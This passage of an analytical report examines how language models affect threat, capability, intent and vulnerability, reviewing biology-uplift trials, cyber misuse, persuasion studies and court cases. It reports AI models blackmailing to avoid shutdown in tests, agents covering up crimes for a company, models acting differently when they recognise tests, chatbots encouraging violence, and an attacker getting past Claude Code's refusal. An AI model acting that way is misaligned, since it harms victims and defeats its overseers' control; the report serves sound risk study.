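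The method works best when an attack already happens and AI makes it more common, more successful or more damaging. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this today, the numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, so the experts have no existing rate to adjust and would have to propose absolute numbers with little to base them on. The researchers say that attacks nobody has yet thought of would need a different approach. Scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control pose a related problem, because they have no baseline without the AI.

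## Whether a model can supply the capability an attacker lacks

A person who wants to cause harm but has no means of attempting it adds nothing to the threat term. If a language model gives that person the missing knowledge, skill or labour, it creates a capability, and the person can now attempt the harm. If the person could already attempt it, the model only amplifies an existing capability by making the attempt faster, cheaper or more likely to succeed.

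Researchers study this by measuring uplift, which is how much using an AI model improves a person's performance at a task. They usually compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, since an attacker without a model would still have internet access.

### Public information and hands-on skill

Sceptics argue that the information needed for biological weapons was public long before chatbots, and that lack of information was never the main obstacle. *Risks of AIxBio* (January 2024), by staff of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, makes both points. It accepts that a chatbot could quickly find a dangerous fact about a virus, but notes that published papers already contained such facts. Acting on them takes long training in a laboratory, which the staff thought a language model could not provide. The risk they saw for amateurs was that a chatbot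 might persuade them they knew everything they needed.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University says in an explainer that even non-experts can cause biological harm without AI, so a policy aimed only at AI would leave older gaps open, such as weak controls on physical materials. CSET also points out that a pathogen designed on a computer is only a prediction until somebody makes it.

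*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the experiments published up to that time and argues that information is an early step in a chain, after which an attacker still has to obtain materials, produce the agent and release it. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

The sceptical case about computer crime is different, because it holds that most attackers already have what they need. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, many commentators expected its ability to find software flaws to cause a surge in attacks. Saxe replied in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that most attackers succeed with simple phishing, stolen passwords and flaws that are already public, so they don't need a tool that finds new ones. Saxe adds that convincing chatbots, imitation voices and deepfakes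 had been nearly free for some time, and that criminals had adopted them only gradually.

A reader of the essay objected that fraud losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. But by the reader's own account, losses grew at a fairly steady rate throughout, including the years before ChatGPT, so the totals can't show how much of the growth came from AI.

### Ability without skill

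In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), Bruce Schneier argues that computers have separated the ability to do something from the skill it used to require. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in half an hour. That was partly bravado, but any such attack took skill. "Script kiddies", by contrast, ran attack tools that other people had written and that they barely understood. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier expects AI to increase it much further, because models can now attack networks with little direction.

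This also answers the argument that the information is already public. The script kiddies' tools were public too, and they mattered because people could use them without understanding them. In biology, the relevant facts may be scattered over hundreds of papers in several disciplines, and a beginner doesn't know which ones apply or what to do when a step fails. A model can put the facts in order and troubleshoot. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

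A model that acts as an agent does the work itself, so the user doesn't have to learn how. This is possible for an intrusion, which takes place entirely on computers. Laboratory work still mostly has to be done by hand, so the two sides disagree most about whether a model's advice makes a person better at it.

### Planning and problem-solving in biology

The early experiments favoured the sceptics. In 2024, RAND had 45 people plan biological attacks, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone, and found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. The OpenAI experiment that Walsh drew on found no significant difference either.

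Later models gave a different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices who used AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all from 2025. The study used eight sets of difficult problems that could be solved at a computer. Ten novices without a scientific background answered written questions for two months, alternating between tasks with and without the models. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each.

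On three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, novices using models beat the experts. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison favours the novices. More tellingly, the models often did better alone than with a novice. The novices asked poor questions or failed to use good answers, and a more practised user could have got more out of the same models. The models' safeguards made little difference, as 89.6% of participants reported little trouble getting the information they wanted.

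AISI found a similar effect when it tested written plans in a real laboratory. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

Planning a whole attack is harder than answering questions about parts of it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios. Most had taken at least one college course in a relevant subject, but none had a degree in one. Some used a model from the start, some used only the internet, and some planned with the internet and then revised their plans with the model. Experts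 graded the plans without knowing which of these methods had produced each one.

The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model raised a score significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields, even though experts rated 19% of the model's sampled biology conversations as at least as good as expert teaching. The experts estimated that model-assisted biological plans had, on average, about a 7% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 23% for radiological plans. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and a repeat of the test found no material uplift in any field.

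The biological result is partly due to the strict rule that a gain of less than a tenth of the scale counts as no material uplift. Small gains at several steps can still multiply into a large one, as they did in Walsh's calculation. The grades are also experts' guesses about plans nobody carried out.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses the term "real uplift" only for an improvement in what an untrained person can do. The pilot study tested employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The largest public test of the same question followed at the research organisation Active Site. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 novices in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, and randomly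 gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory for four hours each weekday. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals and equipment but no instructions, and no one to ask. The models ran without their usual safety filters. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

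Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. With models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without, which falls just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner.

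Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, the share of people who completed the step was higher in the AI group. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further, without helping more of them finish within eight weeks.

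Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, and these things are hard to describe in text. For assembling DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and novices couldn't tell that they were wrong. People who used the models became less confident in them, while people without access increasingly believed the models would have helped.

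These results support the sceptics' claim that hands-on work is a barrier, though its difficulty varied. More than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to grow cells, which specialists had expected novices to find difficult without a mentor. Five people completed the whole central sequence without AI, so the baseline success rate for this kind of laboratory work is low but not zero.

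The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference to completion. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which are both large obstacles. The trial used models from mid-2025, which their developers have since replaced several times.

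Transformer reports that AISI's studies found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This doesn't contradict the Active Site trial, in which some novices succeeded with AI and some without it, because succeeding with a model doesn't show that the novices needed it.

### Trials with models from 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published trials of Claude Mythos Preview with people who had more training. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. Nobody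 produced a complete plan, and the best one contained two critical errors.

A plan with four critical errors fails just as surely as one with seven, so the average number of critical errors can fall a great deal while the chance of success stays at zero for someone who follows the plan as written. The improvement is much more useful to someone who can find and fix the remaining errors. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors over five attempts when working alone, so the biologists apparently added little to what it could write.

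In a second trial, ten biologists used the model to design a plan for a catastrophic biological agent. The graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Sometimes the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out the problem. More than a dozen specialists in virology, biosecurity and related fields also tested the model. Most thought their resulting plans had only narrow gaps, though closing those gaps still took substantial expertise. Their median rating of the model's help was two on a scale from zero to four, where two means it saves an expert meaningful time.

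Anthropic's position soon became more cautious. In June 2026, it said that it treated a newer model, Mythos 5, as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. It called the judgement about new weapons much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, the company wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5, its public model, could give a malicious person "capabilities they could not find anywhere else", which contradicts the US commission's view of 2024. For this reason, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions redirected to a weaker model.

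That statement is the closest to a claim that a model creates capability. But the post refers to Anthropic's assessments without giving their results, and the company had reason to be careful when the possible harm was so large. The statement is a reason to doubt that the results of the 2025 laboratory trial still apply to the best models, but it doesn't replace a new trial.

### Accounts that Anthropic banned

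*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides evidence from real misuse for cyber attacks. It analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each account's activity with a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based partly on how much the model had contributed.

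Most of these people used Claude to prepare. Two-thirds (560) sought help writing malware, while only 54 used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a network they had broken into. Those 54 had some of the highest scores, averaging 56.4 compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The typical user used Claude for 16 techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues say might have indicated a well-resourced group five years earlier.

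The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. More of them, including people with low or moderate skill, were asking for help with live operations. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. This is what one would expect if a model gave people abilities they hadn't learned.

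But the sample can't establish that. It includes only Claude users whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. Anthropic was less likely to investigate unskilled users who achieved nothing alarming, and leaving them out can make skill look less important than it is. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%. There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows what these users would have managed with other tools, and a high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded.

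### Two campaigns

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against governments and critical infrastructure in several countries. The attackers connected the agent to freely available security-testing tools. It then looked for ways in, broke into some of the targets' systems, moved through networks and collected data, deciding much of this for itself. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that the AI reportedly did most of the tasks and that a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible.

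Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. The tools were public and the techniques were familiar, but the agent supplied labour that would otherwise have come from skilled operators. The group still needed the expertise to build the system around the agent, so this is a case of amplification. In the equation, the added labour appears mainly as more attempts per attacker. The simulated experts in the SaferAI estimates never ranked the number of attempts as the factor AI changes most, and this campaign suggests that they may have underrated it.

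In the other case, a single operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies between 2025 and 2026. Claude Code refused to help at first, but within 40 minutes the operator got around the refusal and began live operations. CSIS judges that the operator achieved far more than would have been possible without AI, while still directing every stage. The operator already knew how to attack a network, and AI gave them a capacity closer to that of a team.

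### Novices, the moderately skilled and experts

In biology, nobody has publicly shown that a model can enable a novice to carry out an attack they couldn't otherwise carry out. The evidence shows a large gain on written tasks and a modest, uncertain one in the laboratory. Even a modest gain can create a capability for particular people, though. If the difference in growing cells is real, about 13 more people in every 100 succeeded because they had a model, even though the model only raised an existing success rate for the group as a whole. Likewise, AI would give some novices the ability to carry out a whole attack if it raised the success rate among a very large number of them from almost nothing to slightly more.

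A model can already enable some novices to carry out cyber attacks that they couldn't manage alone. CSIS argued in spring 2026 that beginners gain little, since AI-written code often contains mistakes that they can't recognise. Two families of ransomware shared the same encryption flaws because both came from one AI tool's templates. Such mistakes matter less when an agent runs its own code, detects failures and tries again. By July 2026, the leading US models were completing most of AISI's 32-step simulated intrusion by themselves. Someone who can get such a model to carry out an attack doesn't need to know the steps, at least against a weakly defended network that the model can already reach.

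People with moderate skill probably gain the most. CrowdStrike, a security company cited by CSIS, expects moderately resourced groups, such as the ransomware gang Akira, to benefit most. These groups know enough to check and use what a model produces, but used to lack the people and time to work like the best attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests a similar pattern for people with basic university training in biology, who can ask more precise questions than novices and judge the answers better. If someone can complete every step but one, a small amount of help with that step can make the attempt possible. In biology this remains a plausible inference, because even biologists with doctorates left critical errors in their plans.

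AI mostly helps experts do what they can already do, but better or faster. States that already run espionage operations use it to refine and speed them up, and most of Anthropic's biology testers found that it saved time without giving them insights that few experts could offer. But an expert in one field may be a beginner in another, and several testers found that the model helped most with the subjects they knew least about. If an attack needs a virologist, a chemist and an engineer, a model that can stand in for two of them may give the third a capability that none of them had alone.

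## Whether a model can create intent

A person adds to the threat term only if they are both able to carry out an attack and want to. Analysts often assume that a language model cannot supply the intent, because a tool can help an attacker without giving anyone a reason to attack. That assumption would be wrong if conversations with a chatbot changed what people want to do, or if an AI system took harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

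### Hardening a grievance

Michael Varga, a former police officer and counterintelligence agent, argues in HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* that a chatbot can help form intent. Counterterrorism agencies usually look for whoever is persuading people, such as a recruiter or a group whose messages they can intercept. Varga thinks an ordinary commercial chatbot could have a similar effect without anyone planning it. Someone who feels humiliated or angry might talk to it at length. The chatbot is always available and agreeable, so it repeats and organises the person's thoughts and seldom challenges them. Vague anger may then become a definite aim that feels entirely like the person's own idea.

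Varga gives no measurements of this process, and he has developed a product meant to detect it. He writes that a chatbot may speed a person along "a pathway that already exists", but he does not claim that it can create intent from nothing.

A chatbot would create an intent if it led someone with no thought of violence to want it, and would strengthen one if it made a person who already had violent thoughts more determined. Strengthening an intent can create a threat, because the threat term counts attempts and most people with violent thoughts never make one. Suppose that 10,000 people have such thoughts and one of them acts each year. If chatbots led a second person to act each year, the number of attempts would double even though nobody had formed a new intent.

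The distinction still matters for prevention. If chatbots only strengthen existing intent, the people at risk are a fairly small group, some of whom may already worry police, doctors or relatives. If chatbots can also create intent, any user might be at risk.

Extremists could also build a chatbot for this purpose. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the UK government, considered seven kinds of terrorist harm from generative AI. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) called chatbot radicalisation the most difficult problem. Allen (2025), in *You Talkin’ to Me?*, explains that Hall's "terrorist chatbot" is one that extremists create to draw users into extreme beliefs. The recruiter is still human, and the chatbot lets them reach more people. However, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*, Hall considered the threat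 theoretical without further evidence that terrorists were using these systems in practice.

### Experiments on persuasion

The evidence on whether chatbots can change ordinary political opinions is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

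The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn performance bonuses. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people.

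The AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the debaters, who had since practised against the AI, did as well as the models. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

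The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI model increased it by 21.3 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. In the opinion experiments, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

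All these participants had agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what a chatbot could do covertly during everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each participant's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

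Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by 1 percentage point with the covert argument, too small a change to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people. Basic income never came up for 40% of its users, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics. If the covert arguments had no effect on those users, the average effect on the other 60% was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Most of that 60% had encountered the argument only a few times and in passing.

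This limit would not protect the person Varga describes, who raises the grievance unprompted, perhaps every day. But that person would mostly hear agreement, whereas these experiments tested arguments that people did not already accept. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a test of arguments both for and against people's existing views. When researchers told an AI model to weaken participants' views, the participants became less confident in them for up to 21 days, but when they told it to strengthen the views, they found no evidence that it did. This counts against the idea that agreement strengthens beliefs, at least for ordinary opinions on subjects such as housing and immigration.

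### Why opinion is weak evidence about violence

Changing someone's opinion is very different from making them violent. Giving away 21 pence of an unexpected bonus costs almost nothing, while an attacker risks prison or death. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour. In that research, conversations full of information, which change opinions most, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

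The participants were also ordinary volunteers, so the average effect across thousands of them is weak evidence about the very few people who might become violent. A change too small to notice in the average could still matter among people at the extreme. Suppose that the inclination to violence followed a bell curve, and that only people more than four standard deviations above the average acted on it, or about 32 in a million. Raising everyone's inclination by 0.034 standard deviations would produce about 15% more attackers, and raising it by 0.36 would more than quadruple their number. This calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any such effect on violence.

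A model could also reduce intent. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. If some conspiracy theories give people a reason to attack, a chatbot that argues against those theories may lower the threat.

Researchers cannot ethically test whether a chatbot makes people violent, so the remaining evidence comes from individual cases.

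### Court records and allegations

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told them he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out the order of events. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and did not join Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, until 2 December. Sarai, the chatbot he made there, therefore did not create his intent.

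The chatbot, Sarai, may have strengthened Chail's intent. He told Sarai that he was an assassin, and when he asked if it thought he was mad or delusional, it said no. He later asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him. He came to believe that they would be together after death, which he afterwards described as quite a big motivation. One of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought that the chatbot appeared to have encouraged Chail, and that he was particularly vulnerable to this because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal.

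But the chatbot had also told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told police that he gave himself up because he remembered this while hiding in the grounds. His account may not be reliable, since he had shown signs of psychosis and believed that Sarai was an angel. If it is true, the chatbot that encouraged the attempt also helped to end it.

Lawsuits against OpenAI make stronger but unproven claims about ChatGPT. One comes close to alleging that a chatbot created an intent. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled the delusions of a North Carolina woman who believed her husband mistreated her and would leave her penniless if they divorced. It also alleges that ChatGPT then drew up a plan for her to murder him. If this is true, the chatbot contributed to the motive as well as the plan, though "fuelled" suggests the delusions may already have existed.

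Other suits concern a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A survivor alleges that ChatGPT helped plan it, as Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. Another woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her claim, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

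The largest group of cases follows a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. These cases helped bring the number of consumer-harm suits against OpenAI to more than 50 by September 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew from the chief suspect's use of ChatGPT that she was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*). British Columbia has also sued (TechSpot, 2026, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The alleged failure to warn doesn't imply that ChatGPT gave the suspect the idea. If the allegation is true, chatbot records can also reveal an intent in time for police to act.

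In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida. The eight states allege that ChatGPT coached children to harm themselves (Cassie S, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children*). A claim about self-harm bears only indirectly on whether a chatbot can lead someone to attack other people.

The number of such cases doesn't measure how much chatbots add to the threat. If a third of adults use chatbots, about a third of attackers would probably have used one even if chatbots had no effect. To measure an effect, researchers would have to compare attackers with similar people who did not attack, and find out what each group had discussed with a chatbot and when.

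AI can also give people a motive without conversing with them. Varga mentions reports that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman after a vote on a data centre and left a "No Data Centers" message. In San Francisco, a man with a manifesto against AI allegedly attacked OpenAI's chief executive with a petrol bomb. Such attacks count towards the marginal risk of AI, but they result from the growth of the whole industry, so withdrawing any one model would probably not prevent them.

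### AI systems as threat actors

So far, whoever attempts the harm has always been human. *Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes two opposing views on whether this will remain true. People who regard AI as a "normal technology" compare it to electricity or steam power and expect it to change society gradually, with people and institutions remaining the actors. When they assess a threat, they list criminals, states and careless organisations, and ask what AI enables each to do.

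People who hold the "autonomous power" view expect AI systems to become capable and independent enough to belong on that list. They argue that a highly capable system with a harmless goal might still resist being shut down, because a system is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever it is, if it stays in operation and controls more resources. Researchers call these intermediate aims convergent instrumental goals, because systems with very different final goals would share them.

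In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. It tested AI models from several companies as agents that could use tools in fictional situations. In a typical case, the model had a strong goal, and the only obvious way to achieve it or avoid being shut down was unethical. Some models blackmailed a fictional engineer to prevent a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so 96% of the time, according to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026).

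The Federation of American Scientists reports a dispute over how to interpret such demonstrations. Critics point out that the situations are artificial and that the instructions may prompt the behaviour. An experiment can show that a model can act this way under particular conditions without showing that it is likely to in ordinary use.

Anthropic's later research partly supports the critics. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the models treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems often do in fiction. Safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so it had not taught the models how to behave as agents. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. Even if this explanation is right, the behaviour could still cause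 harm, because a real conflict in a company could also resemble the opening of a story.

Training can greatly reduce the behaviour. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), Claude Sonnet 4 acted harmfully 22% of the time. Training it on examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues did even better with a small set of conversations in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas.

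The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the agentic misalignment test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the test, so their low scores are weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models did in situations very different from its training.

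The 2025 experiments mostly asked whether an AI agent would turn against the company using it. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tests the opposite danger, that an agent would serve the company even when the company's interests conflict with the law. Agents in the experiment covered up fraud and violent crime on the company's behalf. The intent in such a case comes from people, but they no longer need a willing employee, so a crime that would once have failed because a clerk refused to delete a file could go ahead.

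### Disposition in place of intent

Whether an AI system can really intend anything is a difficult philosophical question, but an analyst doesn't have to answer it to estimate a threat. For human attackers, analysts infer the number of attempts per year partly from intent. For an AI system, they can use its disposition, meaning how likely it is to act harmfully in each kind of situation:

Attempts per year = sum over all situations of (times the situation arises per year × probability that the system acts harmfully in it)

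Suppose a company's AI agents carry out ten million tasks a year, and one task in a million creates a conflict like those in Anthropic's tests. The agents would then face ten conflicts a year. If they act harmfully in 22% of them, the company should expect 2.2 attempts a year, or 0.3 if training reduces the rate to 3%. If one task in 10,000 creates such a conflict, both figures are a hundred times higher, at 220 and 30. Anthropic's experiments estimate how often a model acts harmfully once the conflict exists, but not how often real work produces one.

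The formula also helps to interpret a score of zero. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 test runs, its true rate of harmful behaviour could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 conflicts a year, that rate would mean up to three attempts. The true rate could be higher still if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which the Federation of American Scientists says some models do.

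Intent still matters for how a threat responds to controls. Unlike a flood, a determined attacker who finds a door locked will look for another way in. When a control blocks a harmful action, an AI system might give up, or it might try something else that serves the same goal. The rate of attempts could be the same in both cases, but the controls would work much less well in the second. Analysts therefore need to know how persistent a system is as well as how often it acts harmfully. According to the theory of convergent instrumental goals, more capable systems will be more persistent because they are better at finding other ways to reach a goal.

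Replacing intent with disposition is harder in law. Hall argues that only humans can commit terrorism offences, and that it is hard to identify anyone legally responsible for what a chatbot generates, according to the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*. Police may therefore have no one to prosecute even when the threat is measurable. However, a developer can change the disposition of its next model by retraining it, as Anthropic did, which nobody can do to a population of human attackers.

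### Harm that nobody intends

An AI system can also cause harm by accident, when neither a person nor the system is pursuing anything harmful. The smaller equation, Threat = Intent × Capability, then gives a threat of zero because there is no intent. The main equation still works if threat means the number of dangerous faults per year, much as it means the chance of high water in the flood version. Vulnerability is then the probability that a fault gets past the safeguards, although threat and vulnerability are harder to separate when the fault is in the organisation's own system.

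For example, suppose that a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices. The agent makes 20 serious mistakes a year, the staff who check its work miss one in 50, and each missed mistake costs $100,000:

20 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $40,000 a year

A better agent might make only ten mistakes a year. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that people become complacent as AI grows more reliable. If the staff now miss one mistake in ten, the expected loss is 10 × 0.1 × $100,000, or $100,000 a year, which is more than twice the earlier loss even though the agent makes half as many mistakes.

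Some accidents have no single fault behind them and happen when small failures combine, each of which may look harmless alone. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, holds that such accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect each other too quickly for operators to intervene. Automated trading programs, for instance, can react to one another and cause sudden swings in the market. As companies connect more AI agents to each other, similar chains of events become possible in other fields, and testing each agent separately may not reveal them.

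A more hopeful rival theory comes from researchers who studied aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control. They found that some organisations run dangerous systems for long periods with very few accidents. Their staff watch for small signs of trouble, learn from near misses and have the authority to stop work when something seems wrong. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that companies can easily keep up such habits while they compete to release AI quickly. It is also hard to spot small signs of trouble in a system whose reasoning its developers often can't follow, and an agent that works in seconds may finish before anyone can stop it.

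## Whether a model can create a vulnerability

A language model can raise vulnerability, the probability that an attempt succeeds, without changing the target. For example, it can help someone find and use a flaw that has been in a program for years. A company can also create a new weakness by building a model into a product, shipping code that the model wrote, or using the model for a check that people used to do. A defence that used to work may also fail because attackers use AI to produce something the defence doesn't detect.

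### Flaws that were already there

An old flaw helps an attacker only if the attacker finds it, works out how to use it, and reaches a target that still has it. These steps form a short attack chain:

Chance of success through the flaw = P(found) × P(usable, once found) × P(target still has it)

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of finding the flaw and, having found it, a 50% chance of building a working attack. Suppose also that 90% of targets still have the flaw. The vulnerability is the product of these three numbers, 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.0045. If a model makes finding the flaw certain, the vulnerability rises a hundredfold to 0.45, even though the software is no more defective than before.

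An exploit is a working method of using a security flaw, and a patch is a fix for the flaw. Finding flaws and writing exploits are separate skills, and a model may be much better at one than at the other.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of them still had no patch, so Anthropic published details of very few. It also withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this as differential access.

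A month later, the alarm had partly subsided. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some security professionals thought the wider reaction had been overblown. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) found that early users still needed people to direct the model and check its findings.

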